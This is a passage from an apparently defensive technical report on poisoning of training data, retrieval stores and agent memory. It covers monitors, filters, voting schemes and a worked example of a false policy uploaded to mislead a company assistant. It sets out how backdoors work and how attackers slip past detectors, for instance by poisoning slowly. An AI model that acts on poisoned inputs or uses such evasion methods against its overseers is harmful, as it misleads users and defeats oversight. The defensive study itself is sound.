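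The 0.003 level from the random-batch method would catch this change. Smaller bins might also catch it, as the next table shows for the same 250 documents and source.

| Bin's share before | Bin's share after | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 0.017 |
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.084 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.19 |

In the last row, the bin held only five documents before the attack, so 250 more stand out. But a monitor with a thousand such bins will also report many harmless changes, and the attacker can write documents that resemble a common type.

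Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss another measure, the largest relative change in any bin. In the first row, this would be a rise of 43%. The measure would also show a sudden jump in a rare category that the index misses, but tiny bins easily produce large values.

Some simple counts might work better than any of these. A source that normally adds 20 documents a week and suddenly adds 250 will stand out, whatever the documents contain. The monitor should count tokens as well as documents because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who can get only one page into a dataset can make that page longer. A list of phrases absent from the baseline that now appear in hundreds of documents could expose a fixed trigger, although product launches and news events would also add phrases to the list. In a source full of ordinary prose, a rise in the share of unpredictable text could reveal gibberish like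 that in the study.

All these measures detect poison only if it is concentrated somewhere. If an attacker spreads 250 documents over 250 sources and varies the wording, each source gains only one document, and the counts of volume, duplicates and labels will all look normal. Against such poison, a company has to rely on controlling who can contribute and examining individual records and the trained model.

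### Telling drift from an attack

When a measure changes, someone has to decide whether the cause is drift or an attack. According to NSA and its partners, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. They reason that attackers often want a large effect quickly.

The agencies' own examples of drift don't fit the rule well, because some can happen abruptly. In one, a data field changes from miles to kilometres, which makes every recorded distance 61% larger overnight. In another, a merger changes how staff use a company's data, which can happen in a single day. A car-seat recall would also produce many genuine complaints within hours. Abrupt change often has an innocent cause, and the Meta team attributes most of its corrupted data to engineering bugs.

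The other half of the rule is more dangerous, because an attacker can choose to go slowly. For example, an attacker could use fake praise to reduce complaints from 30% of reviews to 10%, by one percentage point a week for 20 weeks. A monitor that compares each week with the one before would never get an index above about 0.001. Comparing the last week with the original baseline would give an index of 0.27, which counts as a substantial change. A fixed baseline therefore helps against slow poisoning, but it goes out of date as customers and products change. When a company replaces it, someone should approve the new version and explain how it differs from the old one, or the slow attack becomes part of the baseline.

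Other methods, such as CUSUM (1954), add up small deviations over time and raise an alert when the total passes a limit. They can detect a steady trend that looks harmless in any one week, but only if the trend is large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) examines gradual changes in simulated environments and describes a detectability threshold that studies of abrupt change cannot reveal. It studies software agents that learn by trial and error, so its figures don't apply to training datasets.

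Slow poisoning produces a trend, but a small amount of poisoned data may not change any aggregate, and then the rule has nothing to classify. In the 2025 experiments, the team scattered the poison at random through the training data, so there was no gradual trend or abrupt jump to find.

An attacker who knows how the detector works can exploit its blind spots. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that data can change in ways that common detection methods miss. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) explains part of the reason. Most detectors treat drift as unrelated to the model in use, whereas an attacker chooses changes for their effect on that model.

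*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that attackers may also add poisoned records during real drift, so that the records seem to belong to the new pattern. During the car-seat recall, a competitor could post false complaints about a second model from the same brand. The investigator would find a real cause for the alert and might not look for another.

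The rule is still useful for deciding what to examine first. An abrupt, unexplained change needs attention the same day, because the next training run may use the data. But the rule should not be used to determine the cause. Du Pisanie and colleagues make the same point about stability measures in banking, which show that a distribution has changed, while finding out why takes further investigation. The source of a change is usually better evidence of the cause than its speed. A new fashion in car seats should appear across several shops, while a campaign may come from a few dozen recent accounts at one shop.

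### Handling alerts

Suppose the monitor holds a batch because one embedding group grew from 10% to 14% of the reviews. The investigator first repeats the calculation on the stored raw files to rule out a fault in the check. The investigator then finds the source, accounts and dates behind the increase, and reads a random sample of the added reviews beside older ones from the same group. After that, the investigator looks for a known cause, such as a recall or a change to the collection script, and checks the access alerts for the same period. If a known cause explains only part of the increase, the rest still needs an explanation. Finally, someone accepts the batch, rejects it or keeps it in quarantine, and records why.

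The Cloud Security Alliance would have the alert sent to the data's owner. Someone in security should also receive a copy, because the owner may be under pressure to deliver the data or may be the insider who changed it.

Companies rarely have time to do all this for every alert. If a monitor runs 200 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will produce about 700 false alarms a year, and there may be no real attack in that time. At Meta, engineers at first received an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a field fell by more than 30%. There were so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. Engineers at other companies reported a similar problem in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study. One described people "getting bombed with these alerts", and false alarms were the most common complaint about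 handling data errors.

Shankar and colleagues grouped related fields so that one fault caused one alert instead of dozens. On Instagram data, their method had roughly twice the precision (the share of alerts that were real) of an earlier method. But they count a batch as corrupted only if a model retrained on it performs worse. A backdoor leaves ordinary performance almost unchanged, so a batch containing one would count as clean. Tuning a monitor to this definition could remove alerts that might have exposed a backdoor.

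Automatically suppressing alerts carries a similar risk. A later version of the interview study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), describes a company that built a model to decide which alerts engineers should see, based on how often they had acted on that type before. Confirmed poisoning attacks are so rare that engineers will almost never have acted on an alert for one. *AlertGuardian* (2026), a system for managing alerts from cloud services, cut one gaming platform's alerts from 300,000 a day to about 15,000, which still leaves about ten a minute. Those figures come from service faults, so they don't measure how well the system handles attackers who want their alerts to look routine.

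A company can keep a list of poisoning checks that no automatic filter may suppress, such as checks for a new label category or a jump in one contributor's volume. If someone wants to silence one of these checks, a second person should approve it, and the silence should expire after a few days. The list has to be short enough for people to investigate every alert.

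## Removing suspicious data before training

Batch statistics can miss poisoned records that are spread thinly, so a company also needs sanitisation, which removes or alters suspicious records before a model uses them. Under HITRUST's AI security requirements, an organisation must check its training, fine-tuning and retrieval data for suspicious values or patterns and remove anomalous entries. HITRUST allows statistical, manual or automated checks and sets no minimum for how much poisoned data they must catch.

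Recall is the share of poisoned records a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of clean records it flags. A filter that flagged every record would have perfect recall, so a buyer learns very little if the supplier quotes only recall.

### Duplicates, rules and unusual wording

Removing duplicates is the method that takes the fewest resources. A program hashes every record, keeps one copy of each, and then compares sequences of words in the remaining records to find near-copies. This removes repeated copies of one false review, but not reworded reviews that share only a short trigger phrase.

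Engineers can also write rules, such as one that drops pages containing hidden text. An auditor can read a rule and see exactly what it removes, but a rule only covers tricks that somebody has already thought of.

A more general filter compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this method. When every poisoned record contained the same made-up word, the filter caught all of them and flagged no clean records. In another test, on a poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes, it caught no poisoned records, even when tuned to that attack.

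Unusually high perplexity, as measured by a language model, can expose a phrase that doesn't fit its surroundings. In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used perplexity to protect Hindi text classifiers. For their tests, they aimed to poison a tenth of the training data, using either an uncommon word or a natural-sounding sentence as the trigger. Their filter removed any record with a higher perplexity than 95% of a clean sample, so by design it discards about 5% of clean text.

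The filter made the attacks less successful but did not stop them. With the uncommon word, average success fell from 53% to between 23% and 31%, depending on which of three language models computed the perplexity. With the sentence, it fell from 62% to between 26% and 42%. Gemma-2B worked best against the word and LLaMA-2 against the sentence, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which model to choose. Clean text can also be unpredictable. Layek and colleagues note that Hindi speakers often mix in English online, and a perplexity filter might well discard such text more often than formal Hindi.

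### Review and rewriting by a language model

A language model can also act as a judge that reads each record and decides whether it looks malicious. This can catch poison that uses ordinary words but has a suspicious meaning. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the judge caught all the records with the made-up word. It also caught all the poison in the dataset about Israeli dishes when given a description of the attack. In a third test, the poisoned records used harmless-looking answers as a code. A judge given the codebook removed all 1,035 coded records and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

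Without a description of the attack, the judge made more mistakes. It flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag 390 good records out of 5,000. A judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it reads text that an attacker may have written.

Paraphrasing avoids the need to decide which records are bad. A second model rewrites every record, which should destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording. This requires a model call for each record and loses exact wording where it matters, as in computer code or quotations. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting also tends to preserve meaning, and therefore many false claims.

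### Spectral signatures

Other filters examine what a model has learned from the records instead of reading the text or looking at the picture. When a neural network processes a record, it turns it into a list of numbers, called a representation, that captures the features it uses to choose an answer. A trigger is a very useful feature to a network that is learning from poisoned data, because it predicts the attacker's label almost perfectly. The network therefore amplifies it, and the poisoned records end up close together and away from the clean ones. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into an algorithm:

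1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Take all the records with one label and collect their representations from one of the network's later layers.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average from each.
4. Find the direction in which the centred representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the table of representations.
5. Score each record by its squared projection on that direction.
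6. Remove the records with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned records the defender expects.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

In symbols, a record with representation r gets the score

score = ((r − m) · v)²

where m is the average representation for that label and v is the direction of greatest variance, with length 1.

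As an invented example, suppose ten reviews are labelled "praise" and each representation has only two numbers. After centring, four clean reviews are at (1, −1), four more are at (−1, −1), and two poisoned reviews are at (0, 4). The variance is 0.8 along the first number and 4 along the second, so v points along the second. Each clean review scores 1 and each poisoned one scores 16. A defender who expects two poisoned reviews removes the three with the highest scores, which discards both poisoned reviews and one clean one.

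Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 5,000 for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one label. In their main results, the backdoor worked on 74% to nearly 100% of pictures with the trigger before filtering. After filtering and retraining, the network misread these pictures about as often as one trained on clean data, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 92%. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures, too few for the backdoor to work. The same calculation did not work on the raw pictures, so a defender has to train a network before filtering.

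The method also discards a lot of clean data. A defender who expects 250 poisoned pictures and doesn't know which label they have must remove 375 from each of the ten labels. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 pictures are clean, or 7% of the clean dataset.

Its mathematical guarantee depends on how common the poison is. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

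where ε is the poisoned share of the records and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If 5% of the records are poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart. For 250 documents in a corpus of 200 million, they must be more than 2,000σ apart. The method can work without meeting this condition, but nothing then guarantees it.

Later tests of spectral signatures had mixed results. In *PiDAn* (2022), the method removed less than half of the poison from a large collection of photographs and less than 30% from a set of traffic sign images, even though it discarded 15% of the samples. The backdoors still worked after retraining. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction was not always enough for computer code, so it used the top ten. Researchers still use the method, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026), but it was designed for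 classifiers with a fixed set of labels, and most of the text used to train language models has no labels.

A related method, activation clustering, divides the examples under each label into two groups based on the model's representations of them. If the groups are unusually distinct, one may consist of poisoned examples.

### GradSentry

Methods that compare records with each other have trouble when poison is very rare or makes up most of the data. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each record separately, based on its gradient, which describes how training on that record would adjust the model's weights. It uses only the gradient for the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into words.

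The method breaks this gradient into independent directions and measures the size of the 16 largest. It divides each size by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln 16

The result is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole adjustment and 1 if all 16 contribute equally. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean record mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its adjustment is concentrated in fewer directions. From a poisoned record, the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the attacker's output, which spreads the adjustment over more directions. The program plots all the scores, looks for one low peak and one high peak, and removes every record that scores above the valley between them. If it can't find two peaks, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

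They tested four attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, with a tenth of the records poisoned, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry caught every poisoned record in all 16 combinations, and attack success fell to zero. It still caught them all when the team varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%, and when they tried an attack they had designed to evade it.

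False positives varied much more. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, the published scores imply that the filter removed about 610 records to catch 340 poisoned ones. On datasets with no poison, it removed 2.8% of records on average and 10.6% on WebQA. The fixed threshold may partly explain these false positives, since the best threshold for WebQA was above 0.8. Two older filters did worse on clean data, and one of them removed nearly half of WebQA.

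GradSentry had perfect recall in every test, but all four attacks trained the model to produce the same output, an invitation to click a malicious link. A simple search for repeated phrases would probably have found it too. GradSentry measures changes at the layer that produces words, so it is well suited to detecting a strange output like this one. The tests don't show whether it would detect poison that makes a model slightly more favourable to one brand of car seat. Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and say that pretraining needs further investigation. Computing time may not be the main obstacle there, because at their 20 to 50 milliseconds a record, a thousand processors could score a billion short records in less than a day, though full documents would take longer.

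### Phantom Transfer

In Phantom Transfer, released in February 2026, Draganov and colleagues tested whether filters could stop poison that contains no strange words or harmful content. They worked with 52,000 instruction samples, each a request and an answer, and fine-tuned four main models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and the open models OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-3-12B. The answers were brief and looked harmless, but the models still learned to favour a target the team had chosen (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom).

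The team measured the effect by asking each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite thing in a given category and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

The team tried eleven defences. One removed 10% of the records at random, as a control. Some of the others had help no real defender would have, such as a judge with a full description of the attack and its target, or a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after each defence.

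| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts, tuned to the attack | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge with a full description | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
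| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest, a general outlier detector | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With only 50 questions per figure, a difference of ten percentage points could easily be chance, so most of the filters showed no clear advantage over random removal. The word counts and the judges caught less than 6% of the poison, about the same rate at which they flag clean records. The classifier stopped the attack only for Stalin.

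On GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets but did not reduce it for the United Kingdom. It worked less well on GPT-4.1, which still named Reagan 60% of the time. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which seems too harsh for GPT-4.1 mini.

Every record in the main datasets was poisoned, but filters that look for outliers assume that poisoned records are a minority that differs from a clean majority. Removing 5% of such a dataset leaves the rest still poisoned. The poor results for spectral signatures therefore don't show how they would perform on a mostly clean dataset. The lack of clean records doesn't explain the poor results of the judge with a full description, which could have recognised bad records one at a time. The team also made a half-clean dataset in which the preference appeared only with a trigger. That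 poisoning survived both the fully informed judge and paraphrasing.

The attack's success also depended on the percentage of records that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 records out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. By contrast, the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested depended on the number of poisoned documents. This may be because clean answers counteract a general preference, whereas clean text never contains the trigger and so does little to weaken a backdoor.

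An attacker who can add only a few hundred records to a large dataset is unlikely to succeed with Phantom Transfer. A company that gets a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier or one model is at greater risk. It can limit how much of the data comes from any single source, which probably weakens the attack even if no filter can detect it. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records, checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model.

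### Filtering a billion documents

Even a low false positive rate is a serious problem in pretraining, because almost all the data is clean. Suppose a dataset has a billion clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches every poisoned document with a false positive rate of 1%. The filter also removes 10 million clean documents, so only about one in 40,000 of the removed documents is poisoned. At one minute per document, a person would need more than 80 years of full-time work to check them all.

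The developer could discard all 10 million flagged records without reading them. Losing a random 1% of the text would probably do little harm, but filters tend to flag unusual records by mistake, which might include text in a rare dialect or the only complaint about a jammed buckle. The developer also wouldn't learn whether anyone had attacked. Flagged records are much easier to review in fine-tuning, because 1% of 5,000 records is 50, which one person can read in an hour.

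Even very high recall may not be enough. If 250 surviving documents can create a backdoor, an attacker has to place about 25,000 documents when a filter catches 99% of the poison, and about 250,000 when it catches 99.9%. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider the 99.9% case for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The attacker's documents would contain about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to compromise a model.

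That is true as a share of the data, but the filter still makes the attacker do a thousand times more work. Hiding 250,000 documents from a monitor that counts what each source contributes is also harder than hiding 250. A filter with imperfect recall is therefore more useful alongside such a monitor than its recall alone suggests.

The weaker part of the calculation is its assumption that the filter catches 99.9% of whatever the attacker writes. Researchers measure recall on known attacks, but an attacker can keep trying new wording until something passes. If the filter caught only 6% of the poison, the attacker would need just 266 documents for 250 to survive. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret, so attackers can't practise on them, and to require several people to approve any change. They also suggest giving different teams different parts of the filter,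 but admit that this slows the work and may make the filters worse.

### Letting many models vote

A developer can also limit the damage from poisoned data that gets through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate groups and trains one model on each. The models then vote on how to classify each new input, and the most common answer wins. A hash of each record's content determines its group, so an attacker can't move other people's records to different groups by adding new ones.

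Suppose 240 models vote on the car-seat review, 180 for "complaint" and 60 for "praise". If the attacker adds or removes one training record, only one group changes, so at most one model changes its vote. In the worst case, that model switches from "complaint" to "praise" and the result becomes 179 to 61. After 59 such changes, the answer is still "complaint" by 121 to 119, but a 60th could produce a tie.

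The guarantee therefore covers any 59 records that an attacker adds or removes, whatever they contain. It covers only 29 edited records, because editing a record counts as removing the old version and adding a new one, which may affect two groups. The guarantee applies to this one answer, and a review that split the models 125 to 115 would have much less protection.

Voting doesn't require anyone to recognise the poison, so it works against clean-label poisoning and previously unseen attacks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also works against backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The main assumption, according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), is that poisoned samples make up a small part of the dataset. Voting would not help if the whole dataset were poisoned.

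Dividing the data lowers accuracy, because each model sees only a fraction of it. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. "Changes tolerated" is the number of changes against which at least half of the test pictures have a guaranteed correct answer. The last two columns are for a variant that protects only against false labels. If the developer trusts the pictures themselves, every model can learn from all of them, and only the labels need to be divided.

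| Number of models | Accuracy | Added or removed records tolerated | Accuracy, labels-only variant | False labels tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 9 | 91% | 25 |
| 250 | 56% | 5 | 90% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 45% | None | 89% | 392 |

The single network that Tran and colleagues trained on all the clean pictures reached about 93%. Few companies would accept a fall to 70% in return for protection against nine records. The labels-only variant is much more attractive, and would suit a company that trusts its reviews but pays an outside firm to label them. Accuracy also falls less on simple tasks. On handwritten digits, 1,200 models kept an accuracy of 96% and tolerated 448 added or removed records.

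Voting can protect somewhat better when each group of records goes to several models instead of one, as in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that both schemes are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the models learn from as little data as possible. If so, large improvements will have to come from models that need fewer examples.

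Voting is hard to apply to large language models. The guarantee covers at most half as many records as there are models, so tolerating 250 added documents would take at least 501 models, even if they all gave the same answer. Each would learn from about 0.2% of the text and would be far less capable than one model trained on everything. The developer would also have to run all 501 for every question. Counting votes is difficult too, because two models can give the same answer in different words. Fine-tuning 501 copies of one pretrained model would avoid most of the loss in ability, but any poison in the original model's training data would affect all 501 copies.

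## Checking retrieved documents, stored memories and tool outputs

An orchestration platform needs separate checks for the documents, memories and tool results it adds to a model's input, because a filter on training data can't protect a system from documents it reads only after training.

### From an uploaded file to a wrong answer

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that answers staff questions from its internal documents. The company's supplier policy requires staff to phone a supplier on a number already on file before changing its bank details. An intruder uses a warehouse worker's stolen password to upload a false policy to a shared folder. The false policy looks like the real one but lets staff make the change after receiving an email.

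That night a connector, a program that copies files from another system, imports the new file. The platform splits it into passages of a few hundred words, computes an embedding of each, and stores both in an index. When a clerk asks how to change a supplier's bank details, the platform computes an embedding of the question and fetches perhaps ten passages with the closest embeddings. Some platforms then use a reranker, a second model that reads each passage alongside the question and ranks them by relevance. The platform gives the model the question and the chosen passages, along with notes from the assistant's memory and results from tools, such as a search of the supplier register, and the model uses all this text to answer.

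The clerk may now get the answer that an email is enough, even though nobody has retrained the model. The other documents in the store offer little protection, because the model receives only the passages that match the question. A store of 50,000 documents may contain just two about changing bank details, and one of those may be false.

### Tests on retrieval stores

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed early on that the size of a document store does little to protect it from poisoning. Adding five false texts per target question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones made the system give the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The system retrieved only five passages per question, so the false texts could displace all the genuine ones.

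*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested four systems, all using GPT-5-mini, on the same 921 questions. The attacker could place only one false passage per question among about 2.68 million passages from Wikipedia. The table shows how often a system that had answered correctly switched to the attacker's answer.

| System | Plainly worded false passage | Passage written to persuade |
|---|---|---|
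| Standard: one search, ten passages | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Ten models that debate, one per passage | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Model that works through whole articles, about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The plain passage did worse partly because three of the systems retrieved it only about 62% of the time. When it reached the standard system's model, 49% of the correct answers became wrong.

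The agent and the model that read whole articles could consult more evidence, and they resisted the attack better. Korn could not determine whether the model that read whole articles reasoned better or had more true passages to outweigh the false one. The debating system, as tested, was a poor choice because it gave no definite answer to 41% of the questions even without an attack. Korn also kept only questions for which an ordinary search had found a correct passage, so a company whose store has no genuine document on a topic should expect worse results.

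Rerankers also help. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) reran older attacks on a system with a reranker that had never seen poisoned text. The success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of a later attack fell from 85.0% to 27.2%. But the team then built a new attack that worked against rerankers. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly found that combinations of defences did best against 13 attacks but only partly reduced the attacks' effects.

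### Tests on agent memory

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, says in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) that an assistant with a poisoned memory may act on the planted fact weeks after the attack.

Early attacks on agent memory often succeeded. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports success rates of at least 80% for AgentPoison (2024), which poisoned less than 0.1% of the memory store, and 76.8% for MINJA (2025), in which the attacker could only talk to the agent.

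Malicious text can enter an agent's memory by four routes. The agent may save it as a note because the text tells it to, or because its standing instructions are to keep useful facts. It may also include the text when it summarises a long session to save space, or when it turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks through these routes on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, but used only the first three on OpenClaw, which doesn't turn tasks into procedures. On average, OpenClaw saved the malicious content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Of the saved entries, 17% influenced a later session in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Hermes saves notes more readily and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw looks up memories only when it decides to.

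Even plain false statements can greatly reduce a system's accuracy. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 false memories to a standard memory test, or 1.2% of the store. Each was an ordinary sentence, such as one giving the wrong number of music playlists. The system's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%.

Dash and colleagues also cite real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Security researchers reported these incidents, and such reports often describe demonstrations, so the list doesn't show how often criminals use these attacks.

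### Approved connectors and write permissions

A company can limit what enters the index by keeping a list of approved connectors that records, for each one, which folders or sites it may import and who can write to them. Anyone who can add a file to an imported folder can in effect write to the index. If the company had approved the connector only for the finance department's policy folder, the false policy would not have reached the assistant. The list would not have helped if the company had approved the whole shared drive, because the connector would then have been allowed to import the file.

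OWASP recommends auditing tool connectors for passwords written into their code and for missing checks on data. An intruder who found such a password might not need a warehouse worker's login.

The platform can also divide the index into collections, each with its own list of writers, and specify which collections each workflow may search. Suppose only two finance managers can add to the policy collection, and the assistant uses only that collection to answer questions about payments. An intruder with the stolen password then can't get the assistant to show the clerk the false policy, however convincing its wording. The intruder would need a manager's password, or two passwords if a second manager must approve each policy. The drawback is that the assistant can't use helpful answers that staff have written elsewhere.

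### Scanning before indexing

Scanners are good at finding instructions addressed to a model, but the false policy contains instructions only for staff, as any policy does. Karunanidhi's system checked every new memory with a four-stage scanner. The scanner detected 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it blocked none of the 360 false memories. Karunanidhi argues that a better scanner would not solve the problem, because recognising a false statement generally requires knowledge from outside the text.

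Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection defences and found the same weakness. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. It caught 84% of the poisoned inputs that contained recognisable commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

Other filters check passages after retrieval, and many have impressive published results. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 evaluations and found that 12 gave no false positive rate for the setting they used. In at least eight, the poisoned passages contained the target question word for word, which makes them easy to detect. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from one such set of passages, the search still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that the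 RAGuard filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. A perplexity filter missed all of them with or without the question. A company choosing a filter should therefore ask how the supplier made its poisoned test passages.

None of these scanners is likely to stop the false policy. A better check would compare each new document with existing ones on the same subject and hold it if they conflict. The finance department could then reject the false policy before any clerk saw it. A person would have to decide, because a genuine new policy also conflicts with the one it replaces.

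### Source labels on every passage

When the platform imports a document, it can record the source in a label that gives the file, uploader, collection and date, and copy that label onto every passage. Without the copy, splitting a document can separate a paragraph from the heading that marks it as a draft. The platform can then show the labels to the model, which may ignore them, or enforce rules based on them.

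*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared these options for agent memory. In each test run, six models each worked as a back-office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, reading outside documents and saving notes from them. Across five runs, the documents contained 150 planted items per model, such as false supplier payment details. Under enforcement, the platform did not act on an untrusted memory until the user confirmed it. The table shows the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

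| Model | No defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but a company can't rely on them because the next version of its model may ignore them. The 5% of attacks that still succeeded against Llama came from requests wrongly approved by the simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten. When Motwani raised that rate to one in two, attack success against Llama rose to 15%. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a skilled attacker might do better, especially against labels that are only shown to the model.

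Enforcement also made more work for the user. With no attacker present, the assistants completed 86% of requests correctly without the user's help, down from 89% to 100% before. They needed one exchange with the user before they could act on each genuine fact from outside.

A gentler approach is to rank trusted sources higher, but the right weight is hard to find. Karunanidhi's system added 0.60 times a memory's similarity to the question and 0.15 times its trust level, along with some smaller terms. Trust was 0.7 for internal memories and 0 for untrusted ones. An internal memory could therefore outrank an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's lead in similarity was less than

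(0.15 × 0.7) / 0.60 = 0.175

The false memories resembled the questions so closely that their lead was 0.32, and the defence had no measurable effect. Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the limit to 0.544 and increased accuracy from 31.7% to 47.5%. But in a test where the true answers came from untrusted sources, the new weights cut accuracy from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the model's input can come from untrusted sources, but has not built such a system.

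A label is useless if the text loses it, which can happen when an agent summarises an untrusted document and the platform records the summary as the agent's own work. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports tests of five kinds of defence on eight models against attacks that disguise the source in such ways. The attacks succeeded 68% of the time against trust scores based on content, and 47% of the time against a system that tracked how each memory derived from others. They never succeeded when the platform fixed each memory's authority by its first origin. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a source check cut the success rate of planted memories from about 80% to zero, but some attacks succeeded again when attackers forged the origin. The platform should therefore assign the labels itself and prevent whoever writes the text from editing them.

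In the supplier example, the platform could stop the false policy by refusing to answer payment questions from any passage without a finance label. If the platform only showed the model a label with the warehouse worker's name, whether the false policy reached the answer would depend on how the model used that label.

### Agreement between independent sources

The assistant could also look for a second source before answering. If the search finds both supplier policies, a well-designed system will detect the conflict and send the clerk to the finance department. But the search may not find both. The intruder can also upload the false policy under three different names, so the platform must count copies and documents from the same uploader as one source.

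Automatic checks for agreement make many mistakes. Kumar and Sahaym tested a check that keeps the largest group of retrieved passages that don't contradict each other. It removed 42% of clean passages and took about seven seconds per question on an ordinary desktop processor. Majority voting also works badly for company policy, which may have only one authoritative copy. If that copy is the finance department's, it should take precedence even if ten other documents disagree with it.

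### Results from tools

A tool can return poisoned data when an attacker controls the web page, email or database it reads. OWASP recommends checking that tool responses match the agreed format, both when developers connect the tool and while the system runs. This check would catch a sentence returned in place of an account number, but not the attacker's own account number in the correct format.

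The platform should label tool results by where the data came from, not by who owns the tool. A company's own web search tool can return a stranger's text, and its summarising tool can return a summary of the false policy. Each result should keep the label of the least trusted text in it.

The tool that changes bank details can provide a last defence if it rejects any change without a record of a phone call to the number in the supplier register. The false policy then can't redirect a payment even if it misleads the clerk. This works only if the intruder can't edit the register.

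### Expiry and review of memories

After answering the clerk, the assistant may save a note that an email is enough to change bank details. This note can outlive the false policy, so it needs its own expiry date. Motwani set expiry dates only on the exact text that tools returned, but this made no difference for any model because the poisoned content remained in the models' own notes.

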